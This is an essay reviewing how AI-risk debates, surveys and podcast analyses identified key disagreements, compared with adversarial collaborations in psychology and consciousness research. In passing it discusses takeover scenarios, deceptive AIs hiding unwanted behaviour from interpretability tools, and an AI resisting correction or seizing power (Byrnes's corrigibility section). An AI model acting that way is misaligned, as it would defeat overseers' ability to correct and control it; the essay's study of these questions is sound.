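Some opponents have later written a joint text that they all accept. *AI 2027* described AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that AI would change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of the two teams debated three times. Kokotajlo's team then argued against six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could control it safely without aligning it.

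In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, hosted a two-day workshop where Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini tried to find strong disagreements about the near future. They were surprised that they could not find any. FRI had run into the same difficulty two years earlier.

Carlini then drafted a statement from his conversations with both teams, and they rewrote it until everyone agreed that it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published the result on its blog in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. Since each side had to approve the description of its own position, the drafting also worked as an ideological Turing test, which both sides passed.

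In the two most informative points of agreement, both teams accept that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", and that if someone builds and deploys it within the next decade, the results will not be normal at all. They define strong AGI as systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan say that its arrival in the next decade would mean their view had failed. The *AI 2027* team thinks it is more likely than not to arrive in that time. The date of strong AGI is therefore close to a double crux, though it may take ten years to settle.

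The teams also agree that strong AGI will probably not exist before 2029. For the *AI 2027* side this was a close judgement, since the median forecasts were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland. When they published *AI 2027*, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031, all later than the year in the title.

Other agreements are weaker than they look, because two people can agree that an event is possible when one thinks it 15 percent likely and the other 60 percent. Both sides believe it is "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI will match or beat human experts on all the main tests that developers were then using. Neither side would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

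According to the text, the two sides would draw different conclusions from high test scores. Kapoor and Narayanan think the tests are poor measures of real work, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The *AI 2027* team accepts a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller. The team treats some tests of research and programming as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

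They also disagree about where strong AGI would come from. Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can build it in a laboratory by scaling up language models, because it would have to learn from real-world use, which would limit how fast it can improve. The *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research.

The two teams agree more on policy than the titles of their original works suggest. Everyone who signed thinks alignment is unsolved, that AI should not have independent control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models. They also want governments to watch for companies secretly improving their AI very rapidly. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such an improvement would lead to superintelligence, but they think secrecy would be dangerous if they were wrong. They also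 put more trust in ways of controlling AI other than alignment, while the *AI 2027* team expects those to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman and therefore considers alignment essential.

In a similarly titled publication from the research organisation RAND, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs ways of living with AI that leave people meaningful control, and needs enough stability between rival powers to develop them. They present this as their own diagnosis of a polarised debate. It may be useful to policymakers, but it is weaker evidence of common ground than a text that opponents have revised and signed.

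One reader of the Asterisk text thought the two sides disagreed mainly about whether progress is limited more by what AI can do or by how slowly the world can test and adopt it. The reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The text contains no direct answer, but the two teams wrote that they were still working together on measurements that would show early which future was coming. Kapoor and Narayanan give one possible sign in a footnote, where they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

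## Whether debate found cruxes that surveys had missed

Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team needed three debates, a workshop and repeated redrafting to write down where they agreed and differed, while a questionnaire can take a few minutes to answer. People who work on AI risk answered several questionnaires in the same years as the debates, and the results show which disagreements came out without anyone having to argue.

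Surveys are probably better than debates at showing how common a view is. The claim that debates are good at exposing differences in how people reason is harder to defend, partly because researchers have since extracted many of the same disputes from podcast interviews.

### Surveys from 2020 to 2022

In May 2021, four months before the MIRI conversations began, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied, and the median answers were 20 and 30 percent (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). One person answered about 2 percent to both questions, and another answered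 98 and 96.

Asking two questions revealed more than asking one would have. One respondent, who answered 20 percent to the first question and 90 percent to the second, explained that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another answered 80 and 70. Both were very worried, but they would probably want to fund different things. A poll asking for a single probability could not distinguish between the two hypothetical researchers who both said 20 percent, but this two-question survey might have.

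The comments also show how much the numbers depended on how respondents interpreted the questions. One respondent answered 50 percent to the second question but added that the answer was about 15 percent on the most plausible narrow reading. Several others weren't sure which two futures Bensinger wanted them to compare. In a conversation, the other person could have asked respondents what they meant.

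In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other" (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). In the first scenario, "Superintelligence", a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world. In the second, many AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically. In the third, many AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. The last two are war and deliberate misuse.

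Few of the 75 respondents seem to have worried about the same mix of scenarios. The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent, but at least one person gave every scenario 70 percent or more. Respondents were not split into fixed camps, though. Their average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, whereas it would have been about 28 if they had divided evenly into six groups, each certain of one answer. They rated their own confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

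A member of the team also reported that the survey's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was 10 percent. That question covered more kinds of catastrophe than either of Bensinger's, so it should have produced higher answers, but the median was lower. The two surveys also reached different people, and nobody can tell from the numbers whether the definitions or the respondents mattered more.

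The third survey was based on the results of a debate. In 2022, after the MIRI conversations ended, Yudkowsky published a list of 43 points on why he expected AGI to end in ruin. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated each point from "agree" to "disagree" and wrote comments. According to *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), they mostly agreed that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over. They also agreed that training a system on a goal does not reliably produce a system that pursues it, and that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning.

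The need for a pivotal act was among the points they disagreed with most. They accepted that someone has to end the period of acute danger, but not that a small group would do it with a discrete, unilateral action. They were divided over whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI, whether narrow AI would be enough, and whether a system's abilities would carry over to new situations further than its good behaviour. They used the most divisive points to draw up a list of cruxes, such as whether AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes good at deception.

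They acknowledged a flaw in their method. People often agreed with a point as stated but thought it mattered less than Yudkowsky did, and one score had to cover both judgements. For example, one person agreed that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialism, but commented that Yudkowsky seemed to expect every system to tend towards pure consequentialism and that they did not. The score doesn't show this crux. The published tables also sort the ratings on each point from agreement to disagreement, so a reader can't follow one person's answers across the points to see which beliefs go together.

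### The newest surveys

In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey and let the organisers publish the results. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The median was close to Bensinger's medians from five years earlier, though the questions and respondents were different. The median year by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving was 2033.

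The organisers also looked for connections between answers, which is usually the closest a survey comes to searching for cruxes. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the dates people expected accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in their risk estimates. Those dates had a clearer connection with priorities: people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

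If respondents' dates correlate with their priorities, the date may be a crux, or something else, such as where they work, may explain both. The survey can't settle this because nobody asked respondents what they would want to fund if they changed their minds about the date. The summit's organisers learned about some of the liveliest disputes from attendees' memos rather than from the survey. One was whether having AI do alignment research is a real strategy or just a hope.

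Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, set out to find disagreements more directly. It posted the first of its polls in June 2026, in Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026). The polls were meant to map the field's main areas of agreement and disagreement, according to CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*. CaML reported the results in *What is the alignment community thinking*. A panel of 14 researchers answered 14 of the polls privately, and members of the Effective Altruism Forum cast 1,444 votes across 15 polls, about 96 per poll.

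A debate could have followed up one difference between the two groups. About 84 percent of the forum votes agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect a network's internals. The panel was close to neutral on average, and some members said the answer would depend on how developers trained the system. On another question, the two sides could have had the same view of the facts, because the comments suggested that they interpreted the statement differently. People who agreed that the field neglects non-human suffering tended to compare its efforts with how much suffering there is, while people who disagreed tended to compare them with how much most people care about it.

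A survey's wording can affect its results more than years of AI progress do. In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every possible task and, separately, when it would be possible to fully automate every occupation. The estimates gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. This 69-year gap is hard to explain if occupations consist of tasks. A follow-up question in conversation can uncover this kind of ambiguity, as Cotra's did with Erdil.

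People who report survey results can also misread them. FRI asked members of its expert panel what share of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that AI had developed along the lines of FRI's "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which FRI first reported as if it were the probability of the scenario. These are different quantities, because every panellist could be certain that AI would develop slowly and still expect 23 percent of the others to disagree. FRI corrected its report after a reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, pointed out the error in November 2025.

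Surveys can ask about reasons as well as probabilities. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts about the reasons for their disagreement. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. Literature reviews can also collect disputed questions. Nanda's undated overview, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, lists four "crucial considerations", including whether takeoff will be continuous and how hard alignment is.

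### Eight cruxes compared

The table lists eight of the most important disagreements from the debates. They are cruxes in a loose sense, since resolving some of them would not overturn both sides' conclusions. "Earlier" means before the debate in the second column.

| Question in dispute | Debate that named it | Did an earlier survey or review record it? | Could a survey ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone use an early AGI for a pivotal act? | Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021 | No sign of it in the 2020 and May 2021 surveys | Yes, and the DeepMind poll did in 2022 |
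| Will good behaviour carry over from training as well as skill does? | Shah and Yudkowsky, 2021 | Partly, in work on learned optimisation | Yes, and the DeepMind poll did |
| How fast will takeoff be? | Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008; Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021 | Not before 2008, but Cottier and Shah had mapped it by 2021, and Clarke and colleagues had asked about one fast scenario | Yes |
| Does AI progress depend on a few large insights or many small ones? | Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | No, all these surveys came later | Yes, with examples of each |
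| Will useful everyday AI products come long before world-changing AI? | Cotra and Kokotajlo, after their 2023 dialogue | Partly, in Christiano's 2018 essay | Yes |
| How well will governments and companies respond to the danger? | Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021 | Yes, in comments on Bensinger's survey | Yes |
| When should anyone trust an untested abstraction? | Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008; Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021 | No | Only through specific cases |
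| How much weight does a long chain of argument deserve? | FRI's adversarial collaboration, 2023 | No, though Hanson and Ngo had raised it in debates | In part |

The first six questions are about the world, and the last two are about how to reason. Before the debate in question, surveys and reviews had recorded some of the first six, at least in part, but neither of the last two. This fits the guess that debates are best at exposing differences in reasoning. But there are only eight rows, and choosing different ones could have made the pattern look stronger or weaker.

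The table also suggests that debates can put a crux into words so that a survey can then measure how many people agree with it. As far as these surveys show, nobody had polled researchers about pivotal acts until Yudkowsky had defended the idea at length and then put it in his list. Eight people could then rate it in an afternoon. So a survey may miss a crux simply because nobody has stated it yet.

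An apparent disagreement may not be a crux. In the March 2022 question session, Shah said that his plan was to find a cheap way of aligning AI that everyone would use, with regulation for any holdouts. He expected Yudkowsky to reply that this would count as a pivotal act and that nobody would find the necessary alignment method in time. They therefore disagreed about whether such a method was possible, which Shah said was what they ended up discussing. A poll on whether a pivotal act is necessary would have put them on opposite sides because they meant different things by the term.

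Surveys did best in the row on society's response. One person told Bensinger that even if researchers solved the technical problems, the people building AGI might not follow their advice. Another worried that competition would lead to disaster if aligned systems were always less capable. Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the company Conjecture, discussed a similar question in December 2022. Alfour's reasons for pessimism included a race to the bottom between developers, but survey respondents had already mentioned reckless developers and competition in a comment box.

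It is less clear how much society's response matters to the wider dispute. In the question session, someone suggested that a major crux about AI strategy was whether civilisation generally behaves sensibly. Shah answered that he expected companies to have safety teams and regulation to do more good than harm, but he did not think this was the main crux. He thought disagreements about how intelligence works mattered far more. A survey can show that people disagree about governments, but that alone doesn't show whether any of them would keep their conclusion if they conceded the point.

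### What Bensinger listed at the end of the 2021 conversations

Someone at the same session asked what the conversations had been for. They thought nearly everyone already put the chance that building ever larger AI systems would kill everybody above 5 percent, and that this was reason enough to work on global coordination. Shah replied that he had not been trying to change his probability of doom. He wanted to understand the models behind other people's answers, because a new model that he found convincing would be far more useful to him than a changed probability. Bensinger agreed and listed important questions on which people in the field seemed to disagree a lot.

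His list has sixteen entries under five headings. Under alignment, he asked how hard the problem is and whether the kind of difficulty is more like building a secure operating system that has to work the first time or like the engineering of the Manhattan Project. Under deployment, he asked whether to plan for one large disruptive act or a gradual series of regulations and agreements. More than half of the entries are about the path to AGI, including whether scaling up existing systems would be enough, how continuous progress will be, and whether small disasters would come first and serve as warnings. The others cover how secretive researchers should be, who will build AGI first, and what governments will do.

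Almost any of these could go into a questionnaire. Bensinger included nothing about when to trust an abstraction, even though someone commented in the same session that different attitudes to abstractions were holding back the debate with Yudkowsky. The closest entry is about how possible it is to predict when a technology will arrive. If the debate's distinctive result was a difference in how people reason, it is odd that Bensinger, who had followed the conversations closely, left it out.

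This may be because Bensinger was giving examples of questions whose answers would affect people's decisions, and it's easier to see what follows from "AGI needs no new insights" than from "abstractions deserve less trust". But his list is also evidence that debates often reveal ordinary disagreements about AI. When they do, their only advantage over a survey may be that someone keeps asking questions until the wording is clear.

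### Why differences in reasoning are hard to survey

In a survey, Hanson and Yudkowsky could both have agreed that people should test theories before relying on them. But they disagreed about whether Hanson's growth model still counted as tested once its workers were machines, and about how to handle a possibility that no tested theory covers. The DeepMind poll had the same problem on a smaller scale, because respondents who accepted a general statement disagreed about what followed from it.

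A questionnaire could get closer by using specific cases. To measure how much people discount long arguments, researchers could ask for the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, and later for the probability of the conclusion. If someone gives five necessary steps 80 percent each, and the conclusion can't be true in any other way, its probability should be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If they say 5 percent, their answer is less than a sixth of what the steps imply. They may distrust the argument as a whole, or they may not have thought hard about the steps, so researchers would have to ask about several unrelated topics to see whether the same people discount the conclusion every time.

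Nobody in these debates measured differences in how the participants reason. FRI only inferred that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, and Ngo named his difference with Yudkowsky over abstractions after they had failed for weeks to persuade each other. Different ways of reasoning may explain why people disagree, but so far this is the least tested of the cruxes the debates produced. It is also a comfortable explanation, because it doesn't require either side to have made a mistake.

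### Disputes recovered from podcasts

The strongest evidence against giving debates much credit comes from a study that did not require opponents to meet. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to compare what guests said about AI across 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026.

The models summarised each guest's statements about the effects of AI, then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises the conclusions seemed to need. They sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and values. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models each did every task separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, about three-quarters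 of which depended on at least one unstated premise.

To find disagreements about existential risk, the models paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions with each of 106 pessimistic ones. After the researchers removed pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, 9,182 remained. The models checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions, and found a real conflict in 82 percent of the pairs. They then looked for the clashing premises. A clash counted as a *root* if it would remain after the speakers settled all the others.

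One pair was the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found three root disagreements: whether AI will become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a serious failure recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of people finding a countermeasure to each new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

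The first of these is takeoff speed. The third resembles a disagreement that Hanson and Yudkowsky took weeks to reach, about how far to trust patterns from the past. Here, software found the first and the third by comparing two separate interviews.

Across all the pairs on existential risk, Koçak and colleagues compared how often each type of premise caused a root disagreement with how often speakers used it.

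| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Speakers spent much of their time on facts but rarely disagreed about them. The method does not produce the same answer for every debate. In the debate about AI's effect on human relationships, definitions and values seemed to matter more, though there were too few conclusions to be sure. Only about a quarter of the optimists' and pessimists' conclusions in that debate conflicted.

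Koçak and colleagues argue that this gives a bystander much of the map that FRI's adversarial collaboration took months to produce. They also argue that both studies trace the disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs rather than to moral values, and they are right that neither study found much conflict over values. But FRI's explanations also included a difference in outlook, in what people treat as the default and how far they trust theoretical arguments. None of the five types of premise covers this. When LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed about whether a historical pattern applies, the models labelled it a disagreement about fact.

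The researchers did find that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, with an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. This could mean that pessimists trusted longer arguments or, as Koçak and colleagues suggest, that pessimists felt they had more explaining to do.

The podcast results may not be a good substitute for debate. The study shows where two sets of statements conflict, but the researchers point out that in a real exchange people might clear up some conflicts and discover others. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, which suggests that the models reported the guests' arguments correctly. It is weaker evidence that the models correctly identified the roots, which is a harder judgement.

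A root also differs from a crux. The models estimated which disagreements would disappear if the speakers settled another one, but nobody asked LeCun whether he would change his conclusion if he came to expect sudden progress. The difference matters because what people emphasise can be a poor guide to their reasons. Yudkowsky had warned that this was true of what he emphasised to Ngo, and a program could not have detected it from his side of the conversation alone.

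The guests may also have repeated distinctions that others had drawn in earlier debates, since people had been arguing publicly about AI risk for at least ten years when the podcast began. The study therefore can't show that the disputes would have been as easy to find if nobody had ever debated them. It does show that in 2026 an observer can find many of the main disagreements about AI risk in existing interviews, so arranging another debate just to list them would be hard to justify.

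In a debate, participants can ask each other what they mean, and whether a point they have argued for at length actually supports their conclusion. This is a narrower advantage than being generally good at finding differences in reasoning. Through such questions, Shah learned that he and Yudkowsky wanted corrigibility for different purposes.

### Whether a few debaters represent the field

Yudkowsky took part in nearly every pre-2023 debate described here, and Ngo, Christiano, Shah and Soares appear repeatedly. They are articulate people with time to write, and their disagreements may not be the ones that matter to everyone else.

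The surveys suggest that a donor who used the 2021 MIRI conversations to decide which questions divided the field would have overlooked much of what its members were worried about. In 2020, Clarke and colleagues found that 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field. The median respondent put half of the probability on the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes over or humans lose influence to it, and the other half on war, misuse and everything else. But in the MIRI conversations, Yudkowsky and his opponents argued almost entirely about misaligned AI. At the 2026 summit, 73 percent of respondents wanted to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power, a danger that hardly came up in those conversations.

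Even someone at the centre of these discussions can misjudge what colleagues believe. Before his survey, Bensinger repeated his 2017 prediction that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk in his first question above 10 percent. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations who replied, 11 (58 percent) did. He thought views might have changed since 2017, but the result also made him doubt his original claim.

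Survey samples can be unrepresentative too. Bensinger received replies from 38 percent of the people he contacted, and noted that some may have known he considered the risk high. People with high estimates also left more comments, so a reader looking for reasons in that survey would find more from worried respondents. One critic of the 2026 summit survey thought the people invited represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. CaML said that its panel probably cared more about non-human welfare than most alignment researchers do.

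Surveys of AI researchers in general reach far more people, but they don't reach a perfect cross-section either. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell said she ignored an invitation to one because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to respond. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses a different criticism, that sceptics gave up partway through, by reporting that 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. That is good evidence against a bias from people dropping out, but it doesn't address any bias from people like Mitchell, who never started.

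Whether a debate needs representative speakers depends on whether its audience wants to evaluate an argument or find out what divides the field. An argument that corrigibility is compatible with powerful planning is no weaker if only Shah makes it. But calling a disagreement *the* crux in AI alignment is a claim about many people, which a debate between two cannot establish. The DeepMind poll was a step towards checking such a claim, because eight people rated each of Yudkowsky's main claims separately, though all eight worked on the same team.

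The person who ran that poll later wrote that they had hoped other groups would repeat it. They thought it would be particularly interesting to include separate ratings for whether a statement was true and how much it mattered. A few people asked for the template, but apparently nobody used it.

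## Why the results seldom changed research agendas

Debates and maps of disagreement about AI produced many cruxes, but few researchers started, dropped or redirected a programme of work because of one. The unused poll template is a small example of this pattern.

### Who changed course

The best-documented case is Steven Byrnes, who writes about aligning AI that works like the human brain. Shortly after MIRI published the first conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he wrote *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021), partly in response. Yudkowsky had claimed that a powerful planner will by default resist correction. Byrnes thought this followed only if all the planner's goals concern how the world ends up.

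Byrnes explained the distinction with a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, pays another cent to swap it back, and keeps going. The customer is wasting his money if he cares which pizza he eats, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run to and from the kitchen, because his preference is then about what happens along the way. Byrnes thought that wanting humans to stay in charge was a preference of this kind. An AI that took all human power now and returned it much later could satisfy the goal "humans end up in control" but not "humans remain in control".

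Byrnes therefore sketched an AI that gives every plan two scores, one for how well the plan achieves what the AI was built to do and one for how well it fits the idea of humans remaining in control. The AI picks a plan that scores well on both. It would not deliberately rewrite itself to escape control, because that plan would score badly on the second. He admitted that he did not know how the AI should apply the idea in situations unlike any it had learned from.

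More than fifty later posts and comments link to Byrnes's post, including parts of his own series on brain-like AI, which he revised in January 2026. A link shows only that someone found the post relevant. But Byrnes kept returning to the idea in his research, so the conversation seems to have contributed something to that research.

Some commenters thought the 2021 conversations had contributed a mistake to Byrnes's proposal. One pointed out that earlier papers on corrigibility had already considered goals that depend on a whole sequence of events, and Byrnes acknowledged that he should have read one of them. Another thought he had misunderstood what Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism, and urged him to express the proposal mathematically for a toy environment. When this objection came up again over a later article, Byrnes was unconvinced but added a note that he might be misreading Yudkowsky.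 If the critics are right, the conversations' clearest effect on anyone's research came partly from a misunderstanding.

The conversations also affected how one LessWrong member judged their own past strategy. In a review of one conversation, which they had helped to edit as an early draft, they wrote that they had spent about two years investing in a community of researchers and organisations whose plans assumed that Yudkowsky's arguments were false. They called this one of the biggest mistakes of their life, and thought that engaging with the conversations more closely would have prevented it. Someone argued in reply that Yudkowsky was mistaken, because GPT models had shown that a system can be fairly intelligent without being an agent.

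The main participants mostly carried on with work they had already chosen. Christiano continued with theoretical alignment research and joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Ngo stayed at OpenAI until late that year, and Shah stayed at DeepMind. MIRI did change course, putting persuasion of the public and governments ahead of technical research, and Soares's Harvard talk was part of that effort. But the change follows naturally from the pessimism Yudkowsky brought to the conversations, and there is no clear sign that anything his opponents said caused it.

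The debates may also have had effects that nobody recorded. In the March 2022 question session, Shah said he was bad at noticing when he had changed his mind, so he could not easily give examples of what he had learned. He was confident only that he would now do much better at an ideological Turing test of Yudkowsky's view. Researchers who publish an agenda usually explain why the work is worthwhile but not which conversation led them to it, and they have little reason to announce a project they decided against.

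Someone else at the session asked alignment researchers how much various changes of belief would alter their priorities, strategy or methods. An organiser could detect even a modest effect by collecting such answers before a debate and comparing them with what people were working on a year later. Without that record, nobody can say how often the debates made small differences. Large differences are probably rare, because a researcher who concluded that their whole approach was useless would likely mention it.

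### When opponents can run the experiment

The debates may have seldom changed research agendas because they lacked evidence. Nobody can yet test what a superintelligence would do, whereas opponents in other sciences can run experiments. This explanation is probably right if researchers in those sciences abandon their theories when the results go against them.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder in journals. The post *Adversarial Collaborations* quotes his complaint that in these exchanges "hardly anyone ever admits an error". One of his own collaborations examined why people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, though that can never be true. Kahneman saw an error of reasoning, while Ralph Hertwig suspected that people were misunderstanding the word "and". They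 ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The LessWrong article *Adversarial Collaboration* reports that they recommended that opponents say in advance what results they expect and which results would change their minds.

Kahneman did not expect many people to change their minds. *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, introduces him with the line "People don't change their minds." He told Big Think that participants have to be willing to accept a draw.

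*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes the experiences of 29 scholars whose projects had finished or were close to finishing, so it leaves out collaborations that collapsed. A third of the scholars said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. None thought the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough. An arbiter who had overseen several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely. The arbiter thought the results had not justified a complete change of mind, because they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

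Research on *working memory*, the ability to keep a little information ready for immediate use, offers a longer example. In *How Do Scientific Views Change?*, Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020) described an extended collaboration between laboratories committed to different theories, which they called rare. The originators of one rival theory later assessed the collaboration in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*. They praised the discipline of studying other people's models in depth but found the results "somewhat inconclusive", which did not surprise them because researchers had built all the models to explain the same core findings.

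They also worried that focusing on the differences between models could take time away from more fruitful work. They thought the most important question was how the mind controls its own attention, and that no existing model answered it adequately. The collaboration could therefore have produced a clear winner without helping them decide what to study next. Logie, who had taken part, suspected in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (2023) that some of the disagreements were more apparent than real, since the theories may have different aims or explain different levels of the same system.

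### The tests of theories of consciousness

The most ambitious of these projects, Cogitate, compared two theories of consciousness. *Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a leading part in this.

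*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported problems for both theories. Supporters of the two theories had agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

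Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronized for as long as the image lasted. They stayed active, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. The prefrontal cortex also carried information about whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but mostly not about which way it was facing.

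Supporters of integrated information theory responded that the results supported their overall claim, because two of their three predictions had succeeded. Workspace theorists published their own interpretation, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, and the consortium that ran the tests declined to give a verdict. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen this. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core that is hard to test directly, plus a proposal about where in the brain to find it. The experiments tested the proposal, so a theorist can revise it and keep the core.

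Work on both theories continued. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) set out further tests in mice and non-human primates. The team included Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who had both worked on Cogitate. They may have planned the animal studies before they knew Cogitate's results, so their involvement is weak evidence that the results didn't change their minds.

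A second project, INTREPID, compares integrated information theory with two others. According to one of these, based on *active inference*, what a person is conscious of can change only when they actively sample the world, by moving their eyes or redirecting their attention. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on an illusion in which a moving pattern makes a stationary spot seem to disappear. In one condition, people move their eyes to where the spot was, and in the other they keep their eyes still while the display moves, so that the same images reach the eye. If active inference is right, the spot should reappear sooner when people move their eyes.

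The two rival theories predict either the same thing or no difference, and with less confidence, because neither deals much with eye movements. A success for active inference would therefore count little against them. Robinson and colleagues warn that, in general, including everyone requires experiments on which every theory makes a prediction, and the search for these can lead to experiments that are peripheral to all the theories. To address this, the project runs several experiments, each close to the centre of a different theory, and weights each prediction by how confidently its supporters made it. The team was still collecting data when it published the plan in December 2025, so the warning concerns the method and is not a finding of the project.

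### Cruxes that nobody could test soon

Researchers have to choose projects now, but most of the AI cruxes will not be settled for years. The METR question runs to the end of 2030, and Christiano and Yudkowsky's best candidate was about AI systems that did not yet exist.

Cogitate's organisers had their evidence within a few years, but it did not persuade the theorists to give up their theories. Events also settled Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, but there is no sign that either man changed his work because of it.

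INTREPID's warning fits this case closely. Yudkowsky and Christiano needed a question on which both would make a forecast, and the only one they found was peripheral to both men's theories. FRI needed questions that sceptics and concerned participants could both answer by 2030, and most of them mattered little to either side. The delay is an obstacle, but the comparison suggests that a test's result must also bear on the claim that justifies the work.

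### Disagreements about how to reason

People who disagree about abstractions, as Ngo and Yudkowsky did, can draw opposite lessons from the same event, so neither side has a reason to change its plans.

The reactions to Cogitate lend this some support. Both sides had agreed on what would count as a failed prediction, but not on how much a failure should count against the rest of the theory. AI researchers have a worse version of this problem because they have no agreed predictions. Even if Hanson and Yudkowsky had found an experiment to run in 2008, they would probably have argued about whether its result applied to future machines.

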